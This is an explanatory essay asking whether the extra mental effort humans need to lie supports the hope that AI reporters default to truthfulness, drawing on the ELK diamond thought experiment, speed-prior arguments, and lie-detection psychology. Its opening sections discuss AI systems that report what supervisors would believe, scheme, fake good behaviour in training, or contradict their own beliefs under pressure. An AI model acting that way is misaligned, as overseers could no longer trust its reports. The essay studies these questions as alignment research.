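# Cognitive load of lying in humans as an analogy for truthful AI reporting

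## The argument from human lying to truthful AI

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and a common explanation is that lying takes more mental work. Some AI safety researchers have similarly claimed that an AI system may need less computation to report what it knows than to work out what a human would believe and say that instead. If training favours whichever approach needs less computation, it might produce truthful systems without anyone having to check every answer.

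Much of this discussion starts from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. The system contains a predictor, a network that takes in the footage so far and a plan of action, and outputs the footage to come. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, then steals it. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of the diamond on its pedestal. It could hardly do that without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense the system "knows" that the diamond is gone, even though a person watching the video would say it is still there.

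The owners would like to ask the system about this, so they add a reporter, the part that answers questions about what the system knows. They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer. Two quite different reporters could come out of this training:

- A **direct translator** puts the system's own knowledge into words. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and says where it is.
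- A **human simulator** works out what a human would conclude from the visible evidence and says that. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and does the rest of the reasoning as a human viewer would.

As long as the diamond is safe, both reporters answer "yes" when someone asks whether it is on the pedestal. Once the thief has hacked the camera and taken it, the translator answers "no" and the simulator still answers "yes", as a small table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lays out. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting the "no".)

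Both reporters answer every easy case correctly, so the easy cases cannot distinguish them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even an error-free list of answers does not favor a system that reports the truth over one that reports what the questioner thinks is the truth. If the supervisor (the person or weaker model whose answers or ratings train the system) ever gets an answer wrong, the simulator copies the mistake and fits the training data better than the translator does. Any reason to expect the translator must therefore come from something other than the answers. One possible reason is a difference in how much computation each reporter needs, and the analogy with human lying concerns this difference.

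### The five steps

Lying means stating something one believes to be false. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. Executive functions are the mental processes that hold information in working memory, suppress unwanted responses and switch between tasks. Liars use them when they have to stop themselves from revealing the truth.

The argument then runs:

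1. Lying costs people more than telling the truth.
2. The extra cost comes from modelling the listener: what she already knows, and what she will believe.
3. An AI system that says what its supervisor would believe must also model someone, namely the supervisor.
4. So it needs more computation than a system that says what is true.
5. Training favours the answer that needs less computation, and therefore the truthful one.

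This argument is reconstructed from the work of people studying different problems, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them.

Step 1 is a working assumption in research on lie detection. According to Scientific American's *The Burden of Lying*, the social psychologist Aldert Vrij has used it to improve interrogation methods. Because a mind can handle only so much thinking at once, extra demands during an interview should trip up liars more than truth-tellers. Carlsmith (2023) applies the idea to AI in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power. An innocent person can simply recount what they remember of the night of the murder, while the murderer has to make up details and keep them consistent. Carlsmith expects deceptive systems to have to do similar extra work.

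Step 2 has much weaker backing. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources of the liar's extra load: suppressing the truth, monitoring one's own behaviour so as to look honest, checking whether the other person seems to believe the lie, and perhaps deliberating more in general. Suppressing the truth requires no listener. Neequaye's *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* examines seven justifications for the idea that lying is more demanding, and finds their theoretical fitness "variable and unknown". Step 2 is also about deception rather than lying, as the economist Joel Sobel distinguishes them in *Lying and deception in games*. Deceiving someone requires a model of how the audience will interpret one's behaviour, but lying does not, so someone who presses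 "no" because an experimenter asked for a false answer has lied without having to think about anybody's beliefs.

Steps 3 and 4 come from Christiano and colleagues. They suggest that a simulator must run through a human's reasoning even for a single question, while a translator may be able to look the answer up. They then construct cases where the translator loses this advantage.

A small literature relevant to step 5 discusses a "speed prior", a bias in training towards programs that use less computation. Paul Colognese's *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) starts from the idea that deceptive programs have to spend computation on planning their deception, so a training process that favours fast programs may avoid selecting them. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews this work and includes a version for ELK, in which penalising a reporter for computation should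 favour one that reuses what the model has already computed. But the same post argues that training could still favour the simulator, because computation has to be traded off against the reporter's complexity and there is no obvious upper limit on how complicated translation can get.

Colognese proposes a change to training. Step 5 above is stronger, since it requires training to favour answers that need little computation already. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) comes closer to that, arguing that developers have finite budgets and so can't let their networks run for as long as they like.

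People have written least about the step from humans to machines. Morales and colleagues make it most explicitly, hypothesising that a human liar's cognitive load corresponds directly to the amount of text a language model writes while reasoning. But they studied models instructed to lie, not a reporter that has learned to imitate its supervisor. A reader commenting on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* summarises the post as saying that deception takes more computation than just doing the task. The reader adds, from memory, that there is some evidence that lying is cognitively demanding for humans, but doesn't develop the point.

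### What "more computation" can mean

Step 4 is less clear than it looks because a language model, unlike a person, can stop and think about a hard question in only one way.

Such a model produces text in tokens, chunks about the size of a word or a piece of one. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network through all its layers, from the text so far to the next token. The designers fix the number of layers before training starts, and in a standard network every layer performs its arithmetic whether or not the question needs it. For a text of a given length, then, the network does the same amount of arithmetic to produce "yes" as to produce "no". It can't linger over a difficult token or hurry through an easy one. (Researchers have built networks that learn when to halt, but these are not the standard design.)

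The network can produce more tokens. Each one takes another forward pass, and later passes can use the tokens from earlier ones, so a long calculation can continue across many passes. A model comes closest to thinking for longer when it produces reasoning tokens, the text it writes for itself before its final answer.

If both reporters answer in a single token, neither takes more computation to run than the other, so the comparison with human response times doesn't apply. Step 4 could still hold in two ways. The simulator might need more reasoning tokens, which anyone with access to the token count can measure, or it might use more of a fixed amount of computation and leave less for everything else. Carlsmith gives an example of the second kind, in which a scheming model has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to fake good behaviour takes at least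 ten of those steps, it uses around 0.1% of the computation. The network would finish no later than an honest one, but it would have slightly less computation left for the task that training rewards. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and allows that a difference of this size could easily be lost in noise.

### A liar knows the truth

The murderer in Carlsmith's example knows what happened and has to keep it out of the story, but a human simulator may never consult the truth. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* warns against the common mistake of picturing the simulator as a flatterer that wants to look good. The simulator doesn't need that aim to say "yes, the diamond is there". It reasons from the video to that answer, much as a human would, and never looks the answer up in the predictor.

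A better human comparison might be a trial consultant who predicts what a jury will conclude from the exhibits. Nobody would call that prediction a lie. The consultant has to model the jurors, possibly in some detail, but has no confession to withhold and may not care who committed the crime.

Some versions of the simulator are closer to lying. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano discusses a system that games its training. It gives good answers only because they score well, and starts giving bad ones when they no longer do. Such a system might have a full model of the world, including the theft, and use it to predict which answer will score well. Even then it needn't suppress anything, because the theft is just one more fact about the world, relevant only so far as it affects what the supervisor sees.

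The argument therefore depends heavily on step 2. If people find lying hard mainly because they must hold back the truth, the experiments on human lying are little guide to a human simulator, which doesn't have to hold anything back. The analogy has some basis if the difficulty comes from modeling the listener, because the simulator has a comparable task. Step 4 could still be true for reasons unrelated to people.

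### Four senses of "default"

"Truth is the network's default" is one way to state the argument's conclusion. It could mean that the true answer takes the least computation, has the shortest description, is the most stable under disturbance, or is what training in fact produces. An answer can have one of these properties without having the others.

A method that is faster to run can take longer to describe, as multiplication shows. A child who has memorised the times tables answers seven times eight at once, but had to store the whole table. A child who knows only that multiplication is repeated addition has far less to store but takes longer to answer.

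The stolen diamond can split in the same way. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021), Christiano gives some made-up figures for a system whose model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. The part that predicts human answers adds 1,000 bits, and the part that answers honestly adds 10,000. The world model already contains humans, so the first part only has to point at them, whereas the second has to spell out how the model's internal concepts relate to ordinary language. On those figures "yes, it's there" is the default answer by length of description. "No, it's gone" could still be the default by running cost, if the predictor has already worked out the theft and the reporter need only read it off. (The report on eliciting latent knowledge, later the same year, starts from the opposite intuition about length, because there the simulator has to carry its own copy of the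 human's reasoning.)

Stability is yet another property. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as missing out on a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. They then reworded the dilemma, sampled the answer again, or added random noise to the network's internal activity. Deceptive choices flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse, and the researchers describe honesty as the models' stable default. These results are evidence of how firmly a model holds to an answer, but not of which answer took less work.

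Only testing can show what training actually produces. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. None of the models in its main comparison, all from early 2025 or before, was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but were, if anything, less honest about them.

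## Why lying takes people longer than telling the truth

The evidence for step 1, that lying is harder for people than telling the truth, comes mostly from response times. In laboratory tests, people take about a tenth of a second longer, on average, to give a false answer than a true one. Psychologists have found this delay so often that few doubt it, at least for short answers on a computer. Its cause is less clear. Lying might use up limited attention, two competing answers might interfere with each other, or people might get nervous when they lie.

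### Four stages of a lie

Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory (ADCAT) is the most elaborate account of the mental processes involved in lying. Walczyk, Harris and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *A social-cognitive framework for understanding serious lies* to explain high-stakes lies. Suppose an employee interviewed with a competitor on Friday, and on Monday the manager asks, "Where were you on Friday?"

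First, the question brings the true memory of the interview to mind, usually without any effort. This happens to an honest employee too, so it adds no extra time by itself, but the liar has to hold on to the memory while doing everything that follows. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of an earlier version of the theory, in which participants reported that the truth came to mind automatically and interfered with their lies.

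Next the employee decides whether to lie. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* (2023), a review, describes this stage as a weighing of goals, guided by past experience and emotion. An honest person who never considers lying skips this stage. According to the theory, people weigh the likely results of both lying and telling the truth. But Masip, in *Testing Walczyk et al.’s ADCAT* (2016), reports that people's choices were related to what they expected to happen if they told the truth, and not to what they expected to happen if they lied.

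Next, the employee has to make up a lie. "I was ill" won't work if a colleague saw the employee in town. "I had an appointment" is safer and easier because it changes the truth only slightly. Finally, the employee has to sound sincere and avoid revealing the interview while guessing what the manager knows.

The three executive functions don't each belong to a single stage. Working memory holds both the interview and the cover story throughout all four stages. Response inhibition stops the employee from saying "at an interview", which matters from the decision onwards. Task switching isn't tied to any particular stage. The employee needs it when the manager asks, "Are you free at three?", and they have to go back to answering honestly. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (2023) also finds some switching while a person constructs a lie, since a plausible lie borrows true details and the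 liar has to move between the true and false parts.

### How researchers time a lie

The Sheffield Lie Test, a laboratory task, measures how much longer people take to lie than to tell the truth. A question such as "Did you have breakfast today?" appears on a screen, and participants answer truthfully if it is yellow and falsely if it is blue. Someone who had breakfast should press "yes" when the question is yellow and "no" when it later appears in blue. The computer records the time from the appearance of the question to the key press. After a few dozen trials of each kind, the researchers subtract the average time for truths from the average time for lies. Since every question appears in both colours, a long or awkward one slows both averages alike.

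The lies in the Sheffield test are instructed lies, meaning false answers that the experimenter asks for, whereas a chosen lie is one the person decides to tell. People in the test lie or tell the truth according to a colour, each yes-or-no question has only one possible false answer, and nobody has to look sincere to press a key. Little of the employee's difficulty remains, except that the truth comes to mind and the person has to give the opposite answer.

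Psychologists' practice of subtracting response times goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders. If one task contains everything in another task plus something extra, the difference in response time is how long the extra part takes. Applying this to lying assumes that a liar does everything a truth-teller does, plus something more. That's plausible, but the subtraction can't confirm it or show what the extra part is.

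In the Concealed Information Test, a participant might first "steal" a ring in a staged theft. Words then appear one at a time: watch, bracelet, ring, necklace. The participant has to deny recognising any of them, so "no" is a lie for "ring" and true for the rest. Most versions add a few words that the participant has just learned and must answer with "yes", so that nobody can get through the test by pressing "no" without reading. Researchers calculate the delay by subtracting the average response time for the irrelevant items from the average for the stolen item. Because the lies and the truths concern different words, and the ring stands out to anyone who stole it, some of the delay may come from noticing a familiar item rather than from lying about it.

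### How long the delay is

Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017), in *Lying Takes Time*, pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants. Each study had a computer do the timing and had the same people both lie and tell the truth, at least 20 times each. The averages in milliseconds come from the 90 studies that reported them:

| Test | The lie | The truthful comparison | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
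| Sheffield Lie Test | A false answer on cue | A true answer to the same question | 180 ms (47 studies) |
| Concealed Information Test | Denying that one knows a familiar item | Denying that one knows unfamiliar items | 49 ms (32 studies) |
| Differentiation of Deception | False answers to one set of questions | True answers to another set | 106 ms (8 studies) |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | Sorting a true event from one's life with false statements | Sorting it with true statements | 149 ms (3 studies) |

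Across all 90, the average delay was 115 ms, roughly the length of a short blink.

Milliseconds are hard to compare between tests, so the researchers also worked out a standardised effect, Cohen's d. In this case it is the average delay divided by the standard deviation of the delay, a measure of how much the delay varies from one person to the next:

d = (mean time for lies − mean time for truths) / standard deviation of the individual differences

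The average d was 1.256, which is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results and the smaller studies in the collection tended to report larger effects. Suchotzki and colleagues corrected for this with a method that estimates how many weak results are missing and adds substitutes for them. It added 23, which lowered d to 1.049 (95% confidence interval 0.930 to 1.169). Researchers who measured response times only as a secondary outcome, and so had less reason to leave a weak result unpublished, found a similar average d of 1.064.

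A d above 0.8 is usually considered a large effect. If people's delays follow a bell curve, a d of 1.049 means that about 85% of people are slower on average when they lie. But this figure compares each person with themselves. People differ from one another in speed by more than lying slows them down, so a quick liar can easily answer faster than a slow truth-teller. Calculating d requires the correlation between people's lying and truthful times, which only 36 of the studies supplied. The researchers filled in an average for many of the rest, which affects d but not the delay in milliseconds.

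The two measures also rank the tests differently. The delay in the Concealed Information Test is barely a quarter of the delay in the Sheffield test, yet the two don't differ significantly in d, because the shorter delay varies less. The autobiographical test has the second-longest delay but the smallest d, at 0.822. So the extra time a lie takes can't be given as a single number of milliseconds, even for answers as short as "no".

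The studies' results varied a good deal, and about 84% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The choice of test explains a little of it, and the instructions given to participants explain some more. The effect was smaller when researchers urged participants to lie as convincingly as they could, perhaps because they concentrated harder and lied faster, or perhaps because they slowed down their true answers to hide the difference. In 17 further studies, researchers explained how the test worked or how to beat it, and the average effect dropped to 0.128, too small to distinguish from zero.

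None of the 114 studies found that people were significantly slower to tell the truth than to lie, but Suchotzki and colleagues had excluded one study with a very large effect in that direction (d = −6.9). In that study, "yes" was the right key on only one trial in ten, and participants pressed it only when telling the truth. The true answers were probably slow because they were rare. Response times also depend on which answer people are ready to give, whether or not it is true.

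### Why interviews showed almost nothing

Two earlier meta-analyses looked for the same delay in interviews and found almost none. Zuckerman and colleagues reported a d of 0.13 in 1981, and DePaulo and colleagues reported 0.02 in 2003, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.10. Taken alone, these results would suggest that step 1 is false, at least as far as time goes.

Suchotzki and colleagues blame the measurements in the interview studies. Researchers often used stopwatches, and variation in when a person presses the button can easily hide a difference of a tenth of a second. Interviewees were talking normally and hadn't been told to answer as fast as possible, so a pause could have many causes. Most interviews also yielded too few answers per person to average out the noise. None of the studies in the older meta-analyses met the conditions for inclusion in the newer one, so the two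 sets of results don't contradict each other.

This explains how a real delay could have gone unnoticed, but it doesn't show that one exists in ordinary conversation. Suchotzki and colleagues say their result may not carry over to face-to-face interviews. The closest evidence comes from Brennan and Hutchison's *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception* (2025), in which students answered questions such as "What is your dream car?" out loud. Their lies started between 181 and 455 ms later than their true answers, depending on the experiment and condition. But these lies, too, were told on instruction and in a hurry.

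### Which part of lying takes the time

Researchers can investigate why lying takes longer by adding or removing one part of the lie and seeing whether the delay changes. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) did this in *Telling Lies* with about the simplest lie possible. Students saw a coloured square and either said its colour or named a different one. In the first experiment the square was always red or blue, so the only possible lie about a red square was "blue". When the computer told them whether to lie, they took 759 ms to tell the truth and 823 ms to lie. The lie took 64 ms longer even though the students didn't have to decide whether to lie, invent an answer or convince anyone. Williams and colleagues conclude that the students needed the extra time to suppress the true answer.

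When Williams and colleagues let the students choose whether to lie, the delay shrank to 3 ms. It should have grown if deciding to lie is an extra stage, as ADCAT proposes. The students might have been forgetting what they had chosen, so the researchers showed them a reminder in a second experiment. The delay was still smaller for chosen answers (62 ms) than for instructed ones (94 ms). Choosing had slowed truthful answers but barely changed the speed of lies. Williams and colleagues suggest that anyone who chooses has to think of both answers, so even a truth-teller has to suppress a rival answer.

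This is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that deciding to lie slows people down. The students chose by pressing a key before the square appeared, and timing started only when it appeared, so the experiment could detect after-effects of the decision but not the time it took. In an older study by Walczyk and colleagues, participants who decided for themselves whether a question was embarrassing enough to lie about took longer than those who lied on instruction, but the delay might have come from judging how embarrassing the question was. Nobody has cleanly measured how long it takes to decide to lie.

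The results on constructing a lie are clearer. When Williams and colleagues added a third colour, giving people two lies to choose from, the time taken to lie rose from 866 to 937 ms, while the time taken to tell the truth stayed at about 810 ms. The difference between lying and telling the truth more than doubled, from 53 to 129 ms. Adding a fourth colour made no significant difference. Having to choose between lies seems to add time, but each further option does not seem to add more, at least with so few options.

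In their last experiment there were three colours, but the students could not use one of them as a lie, much as some cover stories are too implausible to use. One might expect that avoiding the forbidden colour would take effort. In fact students lied about 50 ms faster when the rule left them with one possible lie than when they had two. Ruling out a bad lie seems to cost less than choosing between two good ones. (A real cover story has no list of three options, of course, and its plausibility depends on what the listener knows.)

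Task switching was another possible cause of the delay, because most of these tests switch between lies and truths, and people are slower after almost any change of task. In *Lie, truth, lie* (2015), Debey and colleagues had participants answer yes-or-no questions about things they had done in the lab in one experiment, and about neutral facts from their own lives in a second. Switching from truth to lie slowed people down exactly as much as switching from lie to truth, and caused as many extra errors.

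If switching between lying and telling the truth slows people equally in both directions, it can't explain why lies take longer, as long as a test has a balanced mix of switches and repeats. For example, if a switch in either direction adds 60 ms and half of all trials are switches, the average lie and the average truth both take 30 ms longer, so the difference between them stays the same. Debey and colleagues explain this equal slowdown by supposing that every lie begins with a silent step of telling the truth.

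When people lie, the true answer seems to compete with the false one. Suchotzki and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants answered by moving a Nintendo Wii remote towards one of two options. When they lied, their arms first veered towards the true answer. Researchers haven't settled whether people actively suppress the true answer or just wait for the false one to become stronger.

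### What brain recordings add

Brain scans show more activity during lies than during truths in parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and no region has been consistently more active during truths. In one meta-analysis, 10 of the 13 prefrontal areas that were more active during lying typically serve working memory, inhibition or task switching, as one would expect if lying draws on executive functions. But these areas are active in many kinds of difficult tasks, so a scan can't show which difficulty is causing the activity.

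In *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior*, Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel (2026) studied lies about things people care about instead of coloured squares, using scalp electrodes for better timing. They asked 114 people about their plans, such as getting married or learning an instrument. A few days later, the participants pressed a key to say whether they wanted each of these things, telling the truth in some blocks of questions and lying in others. Truthful answers took 826 ms and lies took 1,103 ms, which is 277 ms longer. People also pressed the wrong key more often when lying. Constant switching between lying and telling the truth can't explain the delay, because the lies came in blocks with only a few truthful check questions mixed in.

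Three signals differed between lies and truths. Just after the key press, the voltage over the front of the head dipped further for lies, which researchers associate with conflict between two responses. Just before the key press, a small positive peak was weaker for lies, which they link to keeping track of a goal. The team added the analysis of this peak later, at the suggestion of reviewers. The third signal, a broader positive wave further back on the head, was smaller for lies (4.3 microvolts) than for truths (6.7). The same wave shrinks when people do a second task, so Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues take the smaller wave as a sign of greater workload.

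That interpretation depends on the type of test. In the Concealed Information Test, the same wave gets larger when people lie, which researchers attribute to the familiar item standing out. If both a larger and a smaller wave can fit the theory, the wave alone is weak evidence that lying takes effort. The dip after the key press isn't fully reliable either. In an earlier study of a planned mock theft, it was larger for truths, even though the lies were slower. Participants in that study could win a reward for lying well, which may have made the lie feel like the correct answer.

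In *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020) passed a weak current through the scalp over the right inferior frontal cortex, an area that helps people hold back responses. One type of stimulation seemed to make participants worse at telling the truth on instruction, from 100% correct to about 90%, but did not seem to affect their lying. This result is weak evidence because it came from an exploratory comparison of small groups and narrowly missed statistical significance, but it doesn't support the idea that only liars need that part of the brain.

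### Does lying use up limited capacity?

These findings show that lying takes extra time and probably involves a conflict between answers. The term "cognitive load" also implies that lying uses up limited mental capacity. If it does, doing a second task at the same time should slow lies more than truths. Aldert Vrij's interview methods are based on the same idea.

Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, collected 21 studies of this kind with 792 participants, more than half of the studies unpublished. In most of them the participants had to do something else at the same time, such as remembering a string of letters. Others used time pressure, a foreign language, stress or lack of sleep. The average times were:

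| | Truth | Lie | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without added load | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| With added load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

Adding load slowed truthful answers by 35 ms but did not affect lies, so the extra time taken to lie shrank by a standardised 0.18 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). This delay shrank significantly in eight studies and did not change significantly in eleven. It grew in only two, although the capacity explanation predicts a longer delay under load. In one of those two, Williams and colleagues' third experiment, the load was a third colour, which made the lie itself harder to choose rather than occupying the liar with a separate task.

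The evidence that mental load shortens the delay in lying is weaker than the evidence that load doesn't lengthen it. The reduction appears mainly in the unpublished studies and in the three that used a foreign language. The most direct test comes from the 12 studies that Verschuere and colleagues class as using an additional task. In those, the delay shrank by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. No type of load made the delay significantly longer.

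Two later papers don't support the prediction either. Sánchez and colleagues had students judge general-knowledge statements, truthfully or falsely, while remembering the last word of each, with the number of words rising from two to five. Lies took longer overall, but the delay didn't grow with the number of words. With four or five words to remember, students made more mistakes when they were supposed to tell the truth, but not when they were supposed to lie. Only about two dozen people did this part of the study, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

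In Brennan and Hutchison's first experiment, the delay did grow with load, but mostly because truthful answers got faster. The 75 students memorised a pattern of dots before each round of questions, either four in a line or six scattered. Lying took 181 ms longer than telling the truth with the easier pattern and 353 ms longer with the harder one, as the capacity explanation predicts. But with the harder pattern, lies were only 28 ms slower, while truthful answers were 144 ms faster, which no theory of limited capacity predicts. In a second experiment, with 155 students and better control over the timing, the delays were 436 and 455 ms, not a significant difference. Brennan and Hutchison themselves came to doubt whether the dots were a valid way to manipulate load.

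Interview studies still offer some support for the capacity explanation. Sánchez and colleagues cite two reviews which found that added load made liars and truth-tellers easier to tell apart, although one of the reviews has drawn criticism. Interviewers in such studies often ask people to tell their story backwards or answer unexpected questions. Someone who has made up a whole afternoon may well run short of capacity while doing this, but a person pressing "no" to a blue question has no story to keep consistent, and perhaps such a small lie never comes near the limit.

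That would explain why load doesn't slow short lies, but not why it slows short truths, which should be the last to slow when capacity runs low. Verschuere and colleagues suspect that a second task interferes with retrieving the true answer. If every lie starts with the truth, this interference alone should slow lies too. But a truth that comes to mind more weakly is also easier to override, so a liar might then make up the lost time. Nobody has tested this directly, though it fits the data better than a shortage of capacity does.

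Step 1 therefore holds for response time, since people take longer to tell short, unrehearsed lies than to tell the truth. It is doubtful that these lies also use much of a person's limited mental capacity. The best-supported explanation for the delay is that the true answer comes to mind first and interferes with the lie. A human simulator would not necessarily have this difficulty.

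## How much of the cost comes from modelling the listener

People taking the Sheffield test have nobody to deceive, but their lies still take 180 ms longer than their true answers on average. At least part of the extra effort of lying therefore doesn't depend on a listener, so step 2, which attributes the extra effort to modelling one, can't be right for every lie.

*Explicit Instructions Increase Cognitive Costs of Deception in Predictable Social Context* (Falkiewicz, Sarzyńska and colleagues, 2015) argues that people in standard tests of lying can lie in only one way, by retrieving the true answer and reversing it, because they have no social situation to guide them. This fits what Williams and colleagues concluded from their tests with coloured squares, that liars take longer because they have to suppress the truth.

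But these tests can't show that modelling a listener takes no effort, because they don't include one. Someone lying to a suspicious manager might spend a tenth of a second holding back the truth and several seconds guessing what the manager knows. There is good evidence that liars think about their listeners, but much less evidence about how long this takes.

### Fitting a lie to the listener

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, know and want. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, tested whether people use it to choose their lies. In their game, a sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many were red. The receiver can see the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or rejects it as a lie.

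In the main version, the sender earns a point for every red marble in an accepted report, and the receiver earns a point for every blue one. A bigger lie earns the sender more if accepted, but it is easier to catch. If the receiver rejects a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, the sender still gets the full points and the receiver gets a 5-point penalty.

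Oey and colleagues model each player as weighing up what the other will do. If *k* is the number of red marbles drawn and *k\** the number reported, the two calculations are:

- Sender's value of reporting *k\** = sum over "accept" and "reject" of (sender's payoff × probability that the receiver responds that way to *k\**)
- Receiver's value of rejecting *k\** = sum over every possible *k* of (receiver's payoff × probability that a sender who drew *k* reports *k\** × probability of drawing *k*)

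The better an option looks, the more likely a player is to choose it.

Suppose a sender has drawn 4 red marbles and is thinking of reporting 7. The truth is worth 4 points whether or not the receiver believes it. If the receiver rejects the lie with probability *q*, the lie is worth 7(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 7 − 12*q*, which is more than 4 only if *q* is below 25%.

To estimate *q*, the sender has to take the receiver's point of view. Accepting a report of 7 gives the receiver 3 points. Rejecting it gives 5 points if it is a lie and −2 if it is true, so rejecting is better only if the chance of a lie is above 5/7, or about 71%. Suppose the receiver expects a false 7 in 5% of rounds (an invented figure), and a true 7 whenever the sender draws one. If the box looks 80% red, senders draw a 7 in about 20% of rounds. The chance that a reported 7 is a lie is then 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, and the receiver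 should accept it. If the box looks 20% red, a true 7 comes up less than once in a thousand rounds, so a reported 7 is almost certainly a lie.

The same lie earns 7 points with one listener and loses 5 with the other. (The example counts each player's own points. Oey and colleagues told players to win by as wide a margin as possible, which moves the thresholds but leads to the same choices here.)

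The figure for how often senders falsely report 7 was invented. The actual rate depends on what senders expect receivers to reject, which depends on what receivers expect senders to report, and so on. This reasoning settles on an answer when two people want to understand each other, but between opponents it can cycle without settling. Oey and colleagues therefore assume that players reason to different depths. Some receivers reject at random, some think one step ahead about the sender, and some think further. The sender guesses how common each kind is and chooses the best response to the mixture. In research on other games, the estimated average depth is about 1.5 steps.

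### Whose beliefs the lies follow

Other explanations of lying don't involve this reasoning. People might add a little to the truth and stop when the lie starts to feel too dishonest, or they might assume that receivers reject reports at random. In either case, the mix of marbles in the box shouldn't affect the size of the lie.

In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds against a computer that the researchers passed off as a person, taking turns as sender and receiver. The share of red marbles in the box affected the senders' false reports. When senders earned points for red marbles and had drawn 5, their false reports averaged 4.80 if the box was 20% red, 5.48 if it was 50% red and 6.33 if it was 80% red. The researchers counted every false report as a lie, including accidents, which may explain why the lowest average was below 5. Receivers were also more suspicious of reports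 that were unlikely given the box's contents or that favored the sender.

Both players saw the same box, however, so senders could have been relying on their own sense of what was likely. In a second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver saw only some of the marbles through a window, while the sender saw all of them and knew which ones the receiver could see. A box might be 20% red overall but look 80% red through the window. The receiver's view explained about 12% of the variation in the false reports, and the sender's own view explained only 0.3%.

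This is strong evidence that people can fit a lie to a listener's beliefs even when they know those beliefs are wrong. The game may have encouraged this, since every sender had just played the receiver. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Lies are crafted to the audience*, Oey and Vul (2021) suggest that reasoning about the audience would presumably make lying more demanding, but neither paper reports how long the lies took.

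A liar also often doesn't know what the listener knows. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke studied this in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, using a game in which an oil company wants to build a pipeline through a national park. The company looks for bear dens in one third of the park by itself and in another third with a government surveyor, who checks the last third alone. The company then reports how many dens are in its own third, and can build only if the total is low enough and nobody catches it lying. Bears sometimes leave tracks far from their dens. A track in the shared area makes it risky to report no dens, unless the surveyor might have found a den in the part the company never saw.

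One hundred adults played the company on 32 maps. A model in which the liar allows for the surveyor's private knowledge matched their choices slightly better than one that leaves this out, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.87, and the difference was statistically reliable. The better model predicted that people would lie more often when they saw more tracks, but they didn't, so they may have been using a simpler method than the model's.

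One simple way to model another person is to ask what you would do in their place. In *Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022), students took turns exaggerating a count of marbles and guessing the true count behind an opponent's exaggeration. Those who exaggerated more when lying also assumed that their opponents exaggerated more. The experiment shows listeners modelling liars, but a liar could use the same shortcut by asking, "Would I believe this?" People might therefore fit their lies to their listeners without much effort.

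### Children who understand other minds

Children's lying also provides evidence for step 2, because young children differ considerably in how well they understand other minds. If lying depends on theory of mind, children with better theory of mind should lie more often or more skilfully.

Children's lying is positively but weakly correlated with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021) pooled 47 papers and found 0.17. Differences in theory of mind therefore account for about 5% and 3% of the differences in lying, based on the squared correlations. In the 47 papers, the link between lying and executive functions was no stronger, at 0.13.

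Lee and Imuta found that theory of mind was most weakly linked to lying when children lied spontaneously, and most strongly when they had to keep a lie up. To keep up the lie that they haven't looked at a hidden toy, for example, children have to avoid naming the toy a minute later, which requires some idea of what a child who hadn't looked would know. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, primary-school children who scored higher on a measure of planning around other people's interpretations were better at avoiding such slips. Executive functions are also more strongly linked to keeping up a lie than to telling it.

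PsyPost's *understanding others thoughts enables young kids to lie* describes a training experiment, which, unlike a correlation, can show that understanding other minds causes children to lie. Researchers taught young children to reason about mental states and false beliefs. The children then began to deceive others to solve a problem, and were still doing so more than a month later.

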